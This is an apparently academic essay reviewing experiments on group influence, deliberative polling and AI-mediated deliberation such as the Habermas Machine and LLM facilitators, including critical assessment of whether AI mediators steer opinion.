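The two kinds of network converged by almost the same amount, but only the decentralised ones reliably became more accurate. In the centralised ones, the group improved if the central person's first estimate was on the side of the truth and got worse if it wasn't.

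Decentralised groups improved because people with better first estimates revised them a little less, so the group moved towards those estimates. This held even among people whose first estimates were equally far from the estimates they saw from others.

The shape of the network can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no such gain, because their groups were also decentralised, with everyone receiving the same information about everyone. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the expected size. Lorenz and colleagues do mention a slight fall in collective error, which they attribute partly to the questions they used. Typical guesses were too low, and a few enormous ones pulled the average far too high. For the murder question, the true figure was 198, the median guess was 170 and the average was 838. People who moved up towards the average they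 saw therefore also moved towards the truth, even though the average was a poor guide to it. Becker focuses on whether the group's estimate improves, while Lorenz and colleagues also ask how far an outsider can rely on the range of opinions.

Later work complicates the advice to avoid central figures. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When first estimates were fairly symmetrical, decentralised influence gave smaller errors. When a few guesses were wildly high, as in Zurich, centralised influence did better, because a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers and so limits their effect on the average. This is a reason to limit the effect of extreme estimates, not to follow a leader. The finding has no clear counterpart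 for values, because an opinion isn't wrong just because it is far from everyone else's.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the cascade model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters secretly chose an urn, and six people took turns privately drawing a ball, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the draws made them possible, and some led people to choose the wrong urn.

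However, people copy less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis of 13 such experiments found that people typically go against their own clue only when others' choices make it at least twice as likely to be wrong as right. In the turnout example, Carla's clue had a 57% chance of being wrong. Many real people would still follow their own clue at those odds, and people choosing after them could learn from it. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that wrong majorities tend to correct themselves in these experiments.

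It would be risky to count on this stubbornness in a public consultation, because the urn players knew exactly how reliable their clue was, whereas someone with a vague first impression of an unfamiliar policy has much less reason to stick with it.

### The same question in isolated populations

When a single group reaches agreement, we can't see where it would have ended up if other people had spoken first. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running the same process in several separate groups. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some saw only the songs. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors there had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with no downloads and drew on the same kind of visitor, so any lasting difference between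 them had to come from chance and influence. The best songs, as judged by visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere, and one came first in one world and 40th in another.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the design to politics. In the first of two experiments, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans in the United States each entered one of ten worlds and said whether they agreed with 20 statements. The researchers chose issues on which few people had settled views, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, the colour of the text showed which party had so far been more likely to agree, while participants in the other two had no such cue.

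Without the cue, the parties did not differ significantly on any single issue. With it, the average gap between them more than doubled. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, compared with only 0.18 for the gap in the worlds without influence. Participants who saw their party take a clear side might easily have thought its principles required that position, even though a party with the same principles took the opposite side in another world.

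Macy and colleagues made influence salient by addressing people "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican" and by colouring the buttons. But participants never talked to one another, and the researchers think a chat room would have produced more pressure.

Other experiments of this kind have found that an early lead gained by luck soon disappears. Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two quantities. One is how much more appealing the better option is when the two are tied. The other, the marginal majority effect, is how much more likely people are to choose an option when it goes from just behind to just ahead. Suppose that in a tie 45% of people would choose option A and 55% option B. If the share choosing A jumps by 20 points as A takes the lead, from 35% to 55%, then a slight lead for A sustains itself, even though A is less appealing. If the share jumps by only five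 points, from 42.5% to 47.5%, the lead tends to disappear.

They checked this on 55 questions from three experiments, including the one by Macy and colleagues. The less appealing side ended with a majority in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, but on only five of the other 26. In one experiment on matters of taste, the researchers gave the less appealing side a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, and it still lost on all seven questions. Early movers therefore matter most when people have only a slight preference and can see which side is ahead.

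Running the same question in isolated populations gives a much better test of convergence than watching one group. If groups with different early speakers keep arriving at the same view, luck can't be the reason, though something else they share could be. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, that decided how much money defendants should pay. The juries never met one another, yet their awards were systematically higher than the figure their median member had chosen beforehand. In 27% of cases, according to Sunstein's essay, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had first proposed. The researchers attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that it is easier to argue effectively for a higher sum than for a lower one. The agreement among juries doesn't show whether that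 advantage reflects better reasons.

### Questions that people care about

Researchers who want to know exactly what changes people's minds often have to use questions on which nobody has a view. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes an experiment in which groups of eight people discussed, by computer, where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns. Since nobody knew anything about the towns, the researchers could decide which three arguments each person started with. They could not have done that with assisted dying, because people already have their own arguments, loyalties and memories about it.

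How much people care about a question may change the direction of a group's effect on them as well as its size. An encyclopedia article from EBSCO points out that few of Asch's participants can have cared which lines matched, and that Moscovici and Zavalloni found polarization likely on subjects that involve people personally. Like naming shapes, yielding over a line tells us little about how readily people would yield over a moral conviction.

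Most of these experiments also finish within hours, whereas a change of values has to last after people return to ordinary life, where friends ask about it and it starts to have drawbacks. Participants also usually learn little beyond what the group already knew. The Colorado groups, for example, had only their own members to learn from. Sunstein observes that deliberative polls, in which people also receive balanced material on each issue, don't systematically polarize, and he thinks the difference in setting explains why.

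## Deliberative polls: what happens to opinions in structured discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public about a policy question, bring the respondents together to discuss it, often for a weekend, and survey them again at the end. Before they meet, participants receive a briefing that sets out the case for and against each proposal. Organisers assign them at random to small groups, whose moderators make sure everyone can speak but don't steer the discussion. The groups also question a panel of experts with competing views. Nobody asks participants to agree, and they fill in the final survey in private.

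Random assignment makes it unlikely that a group will be all liberal or all conservative, like the groups that polarized in Colorado. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025) that deliberation can reduce polarization and deepen public judgement.

### Convergence, polarization and domination in 21 polls

Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for signs of social pressure in 21 deliberative polls held between 1994 and 2009. Sixteen of the polls were in Britain or the United States, and the topics ranged from crime to foreign policy. The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, so there are 2,601 group-issue pairs.

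The researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three numbers for each pair. The standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after the poll are s₁ and s₂, and the averages are m₁ and m₂.

- Homogenization: H = s₁ − s₂. This is positive if opinions within the group moved closer together.
- Polarization: P = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. This is positive if the group moved further in the direction it already leaned.
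- Domination: D = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the group's socially advantaged members started above its average and −1 if they started below. This is positive if the group moved in the direction of those members.

Suppose four people rate fines for non-voters at 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 before the discussion and at 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 afterwards. The standard deviation falls from 0.141 to 0.083, so H is about 0.06. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.675, so P is 0.075. If the men's average started at 0.7, D is also 0.075. These numbers don't depend on why people moved, so H measures convergence within a group, not homogenization in the narrower sense used here.

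Luskin and colleagues argue that social pressure and honest reflection should leave different patterns in the numbers. People who seek approval and avoid disagreement should move closer together and further in the direction their group leans. If they also defer to confident speakers, who are more often well off and well educated, the group should move towards its advantaged members. Social pressure should therefore make all three numbers positive on average, and positive in well over half of the pairs.

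Weighing the merits should instead move people towards the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, in a direction that depends on where they start. Some people arrive with views that are too extreme because they have heard only one side, and reflection should moderate them. Others start near the midpoint because they have never thought about the question, and reflection should give them a firmer view. If these two tendencies are about equally strong, convergence, polarization and domination should each occur about half the time, and each should average close to zero.

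The results were much closer to the second pattern:

| | Share of pairs in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence within the group (H) | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization (P) | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 48.5% | 0.000 |

Convergence was more common than divergence, but it was tiny. Luskin and colleagues illustrate this with 20 people whose opinions range from 0.2 to 1. If just two of them move 0.1 closer to the average, H, the measure of convergence, is 0.015. Participants still changed their opinions, by an average of 0.203, or about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Men and women each moved towards the other's starting view, and men moved slightly further.

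### Could opposite distortions cancel out?

Most of the pairs in Luskin and colleagues' data are clustered tightly around zero. The near-zero average is therefore unlikely to come from large changes in opposite directions, with half the groups giving in to pressure and the other half splitting into hostile camps.

Opposite forces could also cancel out inside a single group, and the distribution of results would not show it. Suppose a group discusses an airport extension that few of its members have thought about. Proper reflection alone would raise the standard deviation of their opinions from 0.15 to 0.25, but the wish to fit in keeps it at 0.15. H is then zero, as it might be in a group that had reflected well and felt no pressure.

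The argument therefore depends on how opinions before the poll compare with full-consideration attitudes, which nobody can observe. Luskin and colleagues assume that people start out too extreme about as often as too neutral, which they call the safest guess, but they have no independent measurement of this. Several of the polls were about how Texas utilities should meet future demand for electricity, and many people probably had no firm view on that. Reflection should have increased disagreement there, so a value of H near zero would be less reassuring.

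Random answers can produce similar numbers. If participants had answered both surveys at random, their groups would have converged about half the time. The groups would also have seemed to moderate, because a group whose first average was high by luck would usually score lower the second time. This may explain some of the small average movement towards the midpoint.

An influence that affected every group equally would not show up in any of the three numbers. The briefing could be such an influence, because all the groups in a poll read the same one. If a slanted briefing moved every participant 0.1 towards approving the airport, the spread within each group would stay the same. Groups that already favoured the airport would seem to polarize and groups that opposed it would seem to moderate, so average polarization could still be close to zero.

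Even so, these polls are good evidence against the claim that discussion inevitably makes people conform. A strong pressure to conform would have shown up in the results unless something about as strong had opposed it in most of the polls. There is much weaker evidence that participants moved towards what they would think after considering the issues fully.

Luskin and colleagues attribute the low convergence partly to the design. Deliberative polls don't ask for a joint decision, they discourage participants from announcing their overall positions along the way, and they select participants and assign them to groups at random. When a discussion aims at consensus, people have a reason to converge, so their convergence is less informative. The Habermas Machine differs on the first two points because it asks participants to endorse a group statement and shows them a draft midway.

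### Opinion mixing

Two groups can converge by the same amount in very different ways. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing these ways by checking whether the same people still hold the higher and lower positions after discussion. It calls a change in that order "opinion mixing".

Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and their ratings end up closer together in one of two ways:

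| | Before | After, same order | After, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ewa | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Both outcomes contain the ratings 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so they have the same average and spread. In the middle column, Ana and Ewa each move one point towards the centre, and nobody's rank changes. In the last column, Ewa goes from the strongest supporter to the second most sceptical, and Carla becomes the strongest supporter.

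Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, puts a number on the difference. It compares every pair of people and asks whether the one who was higher before is still higher afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the middle column, all ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the last column, five pairs keep their order and five reverse, so τ is 0. If everybody moves by the same amount in the same direction, or halfway to the average, τ stays at 1.

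Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online deliberative polls, both held with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll covered safety and harassment in virtual worlds and drew participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and took place in four countries. An automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group, which answered both surveys but had no briefing or discussion.

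| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Questions | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, the correlation was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, but the difference is small. In 2022, the control group's τ of 0.296 means that about 35% of pairs changed order, even though nobody had briefed the group or asked it to discuss anything. Among people who deliberated, the share was about 38%. In 2023, the shares were 31% in the control group and 34% among people who deliberated. Most of the reshuffling in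 these polls would have happened without deliberation, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

In 2022 the spread of opinion fell slightly among people who deliberated, but it fell more in the control group. Without that comparison, the fall would have suggested that discussion brought people together. Answering a survey twice seems to make opinions converge slightly on almost every question, whereas deliberation made them converge on some questions and diverge on others.

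Luskin and colleagues' analysis compares participants only with their own earlier answers. If repeated surveying reduced variance by 6% or 7% in their polls too, the standard deviation would fall by about 3%. For a group with a typical standard deviation of 0.25, H would then be about 0.008, more than half of the 0.013 they found. This comparison is rough because the polls and questions differ, but it suggests that discussion may have caused little of the convergence.

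### What mixing can reveal about conformity

Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of genuine reconsideration, while convergence that preserves the order fits social conformity, but neither inference is reliable.

People can learn something from a discussion without changing their order. If a group hears that an airport extension will cost twice as much as everyone thought, each member may sensibly lower their rating by two points. τ is then 1, even though everyone has responded to a good reason. The order can also change because people answer carelessly. Comparison with the control group accounts for ordinary carelessness, but not for extra uncertainty that the discussion creates, for example by leaving people confused.

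A bigger problem is that Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across the whole sample rather than within each small group. Conformity inside the groups can then look like mixing. Suppose Ana and Dan start at 2 and 6 in a room where the early speakers support a proposal, and end at 6 and 7. Ben and Ewa start at 4 and 8 in a room where the early speakers oppose it, and end at 3 and 4. Within each room the gap narrows and the order stays the same, so τ is 1. Across all four people, three of the six pairs reverse order, so τ is 0. In Macy and colleagues' online worlds, the first few answers largely decided which party supported an issue, which suggests that little more than luck can send groups in different directions.

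It would be more informative to calculate τ within each group and report how far the groups' averages moved apart. If people changed places within their groups and the groups still ended close together, conformity within groups would be a poor explanation. A shared briefing could still have influenced everyone, and the changes in place can't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

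### Which contributions moved people

Goyal and colleagues ran a more direct test using transcripts from a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. There, 617 people in 116 groups discussed proposals such as electing the president by popular vote and taxing great wealth. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements on whether it supported the proposal, whether it used examples or anecdotes to back up its point, and whether it added anything new.

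The more support a group's members expressed, the more the group's opinion moved toward support. Statements were scored 0 for opposition, 1 for neutral and 2 for support, and each extra point in a group's average score went with a further shift in opinion of 1.6 points out of 10. The link was stronger when members gave more justification for their statements. It also held for people who said nothing on the topic, about 28% of a typical group. Their opinions shifted by about 1.2 points for each extra point of support.

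The role of justification is encouraging, because pure conformity would make people follow the balance of support whether or not anyone explained it. But this event had no control group, and researchers did not vary the arguments. Participants who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing may have supported the proposal and explained themselves well. The measure of justification is also modest, since a vivid story about one family that lost its home would count as justification even if the case was very unusual.

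Goyal and colleagues found no sign that new arguments strengthened the link, and they infer that giving reasons matters more than adding information. But their estimate for new arguments is too imprecise to support much of a contrast, since it is compatible with no effect and also with an effect almost as large as the one they found for giving reasons.

A field experiment in the United States gives better causal evidence. On 26 June 2010, the organisation AmericaSpeaks held meetings in 19 cities about the federal budget deficit. Nearly 3,000 people took part, and the organisers randomly assigned them to tables of about ten, so some tables were more conservative than others by chance. If similar people ended up with different opinions at different tables, their tablemates must have caused the difference.

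People at more conservative tables ended up more conservative than similar people at more liberal ones. This was about equally true of liberals, moderates and conservatives, so people were not especially responsive to their own side. People at the same table also tended to shift together on particular proposals, such as a federal sales tax, in ways that their general ideology didn't explain. Those who found the discussion informative were more likely to move towards policies that their side usually opposes. The effects of the table were similar at an earlier event on health care in California.

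The researchers describe this as persuasion and rule out conformity because participants completed the final survey privately. Privacy makes it unlikely that people were only pretending to agree, but it doesn't rule out informational influence.

A person's full-consideration attitude to a sales tax can't depend on which table they sat at in June 2010. If the seating plan made a large difference, at least some participants must have ended the day far from that attitude. They may all have moved closer to it during the day, but a table's agreement is weak evidence of what its members would think after hearing from the other tables.

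### Agreeing about what the disagreement is about

Deliberation can also change how people's preferences fit together without bringing people closer to the same answer. Suppose a city has to choose between coal, gas and wind power. A third of residents rank them coal, gas, wind; a third rank them gas, wind, coal; and a third rank them wind, coal, gas. Two-thirds prefer coal to gas, two-thirds prefer gas to wind, and two-thirds prefer wind to coal. Whichever option wins, a majority would rather have another one.

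This can't happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be placed along one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Coal, gas and wind might be ordered from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. The residents who rank wind first, coal second and gas last don't fit that line, because they prefer both ends to the middle.

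In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, that share rose by an average of ten percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy in Texas, and hardly changed on prominent ones such as the British monarchy. The average rise was about 15 points among participants who finished the poll knowing more and five among those who knew less.

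By List and colleagues' measure, agreement on a favourite option rose in only four of the 13 cases and fell slightly on average. Participants were coming to see the options as lying along the same line, but they still disagreed about which position on it was best. This pattern resembles the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, and a survey that measured only the spread of opinion would not detect it.

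However, the shared line may come from a common source, such as the briefing. If the briefing presents energy policy as a trade-off between cost and pollution, people who read it carefully will learn to rank the options that way. An experiment within one of the polls, in New Haven, suggests that most of the change came from the event itself and not from preparation at home, but everyone at the event had the same briefing and heard the same experts. Once the group has settled on that line, people may also find it harder to get a hearing for concerns unrelated to cost or pollution, such as an objection to wind turbines on a sacred hill.

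### Consistency between reasons and preferences

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) compare people's policy preferences with the considerations behind them. Their Deliberative Reason Index builds on Niemeyer and Dryzek's idea that people who share preferences should share the relevant reasons. Each participant sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how much they agree with each, then ranks a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their views of the statements are and how similar their policy rankings are. The index is high if the two similarities match. Two people who disagree equally strongly about the considerations and the policies are therefore as consistent as two people who agree about both.

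The index rose in 16 of 19 deliberative forums, most of them made up of ordinary citizens. In the jury on the Bloomfield Track, it rose from −0.07, about what random answers would give, to 0.49. In a Swedish study, it rose in both groups that deliberated but not in the control group. Forums in which participants first spent time building trust and writing their own rules for discussion improved the most, especially on complex questions. The data are incomplete, and the main analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated.

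Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the index, because people who give in to a group adopt its preferred policy without adopting its reasons. That holds for a pair whose reasons and preferences matched to begin with. But conformity can raise the index when people agree more about the considerations than about the policies, which the researchers report was often the case before deliberation in these forums. Suppose two jurors have a similarity of 0.6 on the considerations and 0.1 on the policies. If one simply copies enough of the other's policy ranking to raise the second figure to 0.6, the two figures match and the pair becomes perfectly consistent.

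Niemeyer and colleagues have a better argument, based on the pairs of participants who went on disagreeing. Many of these pairs also became more consistent, as their differences over policy came to match their differences over the considerations. Copying a majority would not easily produce this pattern, but a single persuasive account of the issue could, if it taught everyone which considerations go with which policy. The researchers think this is unlikely when the participants are diverse and advocates from different sides present their own cases. That defence would not apply to a forum in which one AI system wrote the briefing, answered the questions and summarised the discussion.

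### Whether the changes last

Almost all of these results compare opinions before an event with opinions at its end, when the arguments are fresh and participants have just spent hours or days with people they may have come to like. America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, included a follow-up about a year later. People who had deliberated voted differently from a control group, which the researchers attributed to a lasting increase in political engagement. The event evidently had some long-term effect, but a change in voting doesn't show that someone who had softened on immigration still held the softer view.

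Even a follow-up on each opinion would be hard to interpret. If participants went back to their old views, they might no longer be influenced by the group, or they might be hearing only one side again from friends and news sources. If the new views lasted, participants might still find the reasons convincing, or they might be reluctant to reverse a change of mind they had told everyone at home about. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask participants months later for their reasons, and whether they could still state the best case against their own view.

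## Trials of AI mediators and AI reflection aids

Unlike a deliberative poll, a Habermas Machine session works toward a text that the group can endorse. Trials compared the system with human mediators and with a plain exchange of opinions, so they are a good starting point for asking which of the five routes to agreement AI mediation takes: weighing reasons, learning facts, conforming, following the AI's leaning, or approving vague wording.

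### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The system that Tessler and colleagues built contains two language models. One writes drafts, and a much smaller one predicts how each participant would rank them. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words and usually include a reason.
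2. The first model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. The second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats this to get several winners, which the participants then rate and rank themselves.
5. The participants privately criticise the statement they ranked top as a group.
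6. The system writes revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques as well. The participants rank these, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed its statements. It uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose there are three drafts on compulsory voting: A rejects fines, B supports them, and C calls for better civic education. Ana and Ben would rank them A, C, B. Carla and Dan would rank them B, C, A, and Ewa would rank them C, A, B. Three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C wins even though only Ewa puts it first. (If no draft beats all the others, the method compares chains of such victories. It also prevents near-identical drafts from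 splitting the vote.)

Draft C might win because it is a good compromise or because it avoids the question. The election result doesn't show which, since the election uses only predictions of what people will endorse.

### Why people preferred its statements

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents in total, so each result comes from a smaller sample. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants still chose the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20% longer, which helped, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. The result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator.

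People's preference for a statement is weak evidence of why they agree. But they probably didn't prefer the machine's statements for being vague, because a separate panel of 155 people rated those statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. The panel saw no difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether they preferred it only because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. People ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher, so their objections affected the text in ways they valued.

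### Which routes could explain the change in opinion

Participants also rated a fixed sentence, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measure agreement as the gap between the two sides' shares of the group. This gap grew by about eight percentage points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. In one of the three experiments, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. The index depends only on how many people are on each side, so it would not detect opinion mixing, in which people switch sides without changing the totals.

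Vague wording can't fully explain this rise, because people were rating a separate sentence and not the group's text.

To find out whether mediation was necessary, the researchers had 372 other people read and rate one another's opinions without a mediator. Agreement in these groups didn't change. These participants saw everyone's position and all the facts in one another's opinions, so learning these things from others can't easily explain the convergence in the mediated groups.

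However, the comparison does not rule out conformity. Someone who wants to fit in needs to know what the group thinks, and a text presented as the group's opinion makes that much clearer than several conflicting paragraphs. The unmediated groups also had no critique stage, so they did less thinking and writing about each question. The extra convergence might come from the mediator's clear organisation of reasons, the authority of a group verdict, the additional thinking and writing, or the AI's leaning.

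In the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is some evidence that they did not conform to win approval. It is weaker evidence against informational influence, because people who treat the group's verdict as a sign of what is true may not feel pressured by it.

Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the initial minority in 20% to 26%. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because random answers would tend to shrink majorities. In deliberative polls, by contrast, groups became slightly less extreme on average. In the mediated groups, the majority may have had better reasons, or just more of them, or people may have been persuaded by its size.

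The critiques moved the group statements towards the minority, while people's opinions shifted towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and then estimated how much weight a statement gave to each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. One possible explanation is that dissenters find it easier to accept the majority's conclusion once the text acknowledges their objection. The measure covers only a statement's overall leaning, so it can't show whether any particular objection survived.

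### The same mediator in every group

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. Over three weekly sessions, all the groups discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally include. Agreement within groups rose much as before. In addition, on five questions the groups tended to move in the same direction:

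| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and opinions on Brexit didn't change at all. Still, chance differences in who was in each group can't easily explain why separate groups moved the same way. The groups may have found the same reasons convincing, but they also shared a mediator, and its leaning could have produced the same result.

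The researchers tested for this by checking whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements lay on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They found no significant relationship and concluded that AI bias had not caused the shifts. The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The estimated relationship was positive but imprecise, compatible with zero or with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate. The position of a text on the line also matched people's own ratings only moderately well, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. More importantly, the test relies on differences between groups. If the mediator had leaned equally towards shorter prison sentences in every group, all the groups might have shifted together, and the relationship would still have been zero.

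Two other findings make a strong bias less likely. A simple left-wing leaning would not explain the rise in support for national pride. In an exploratory analysis of the earlier comparison with human mediators, opinions also converged in rounds where the human's statement won, so convergence does not require an AI's leaning, and the mediation procedure may be enough to produce it.

Language models can slant a text while editing it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several companies nudged human-written texts in favour of gun control and against atheism. In its simulations of social networks, these small biases grew as simulated users responded to one another's edited posts. The simulations show how a bias could spread, but they don't measure its effect on real people.

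A direct test would be to randomly assign groups to mediators with different leanings and compare the groups' final positions. Tessler and colleagues report no such comparison and no delayed follow-up. Participants gave their final ratings immediately after the last round.

### What critics of the design object to

Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine treats people's preferences as formed before deliberation, so that the system only has to satisfy them, and that participants never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. The trials don't support the first objection, since many participants changed their opinions. The second is more serious, because Ewa can criticise the group's draft but can't ask Ben why he thinks fines are coercive or tell him that his answer doesn't convince her.

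Palomo Hernández also says that the design misreads Habermas because it doesn't allow deliberation to end without agreement. On his reading, Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it. The procedure does always return a winning statement, and it has no step where the group can declare its positions irreconcilable. But the winning statement may describe a disagreement, and participants can rate it low.

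Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but thinks that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, who it includes and what kind of rationality it assumes. According to a critique in *Communications of the ACM*, disagreement and emotional responses help people understand the values behind a position. If so, a mediator that turns an angry paragraph about asylum into a balanced sentence may remove information that others need in order to reconsider their views.

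Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that the system could write statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would suit the aim of meta-consensus. They also concede that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, and that nobody knows how much this affects whether an agreement lasts.

They identify two further weaknesses. First, the system relies on people being sincere, so someone who learned how it works could misstate their opinion to move the group's statement closer to their real view. Second, the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence in the simulated election without anyone noticing. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

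### Steering without extra agreement

In the Habermas Machine trials, opinions converged, but the reason was unclear. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later found no detectable gain in agreement, but signs that AI had changed what people decided. Groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute text discussions: one without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised, and one with an AI facilitator that asked questions when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons. Afterwards, each member privately chose how to split the money.

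Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high because Parisi and colleagues gave groups that agreed more a greater say in the final donations. The median agreement score was 91 out of 100 after the first round of discussion, which left little room for improvement.

But people who had a facilitator gave less to one charity, the Global Fund for Women. Its share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They also used an ordinary t-test, which overstates certainty if it counts members of the same group as separate observations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though testing several charities would not easily explain a result this strong (p < 0.001).

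The facilitators may have influenced decisions without having any opinion about charities. In the transcripts, they often restated splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have made those splits seem more official. Suppose Ana casually suggests giving 10% to one charity, while Ben and Carla had 30% in mind. If the facilitator repeats Ana's figure in a summary, everyone adjusts from that number. A mediator can influence a decision just by choosing what to repeat, and a measure of agreement would not reveal that influence.

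Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they divided the conversation about as unequally as without one, and each group sent slightly fewer messages of its own. In discussions with the summarising facilitator, the AI wrote an average of 186 words, while the three humans together wrote 128. People's sense that a process was fair is therefore poor evidence that it didn't steer them. The same is true of the favourable surveys from the Habermas Machine trials.

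*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that testing mediators on simulated participants, though cheaper than testing them on real groups, would overstate how well they produce agreement. When AI agents replayed human discussions, they reached more consensus than the humans had. The researchers had given the agents people's starting beliefs, but the agents didn't reliably keep them. During discussion, the accuracy of one type of agent rose from 11% to 85%.

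### Seeking consensus or adding a missing view

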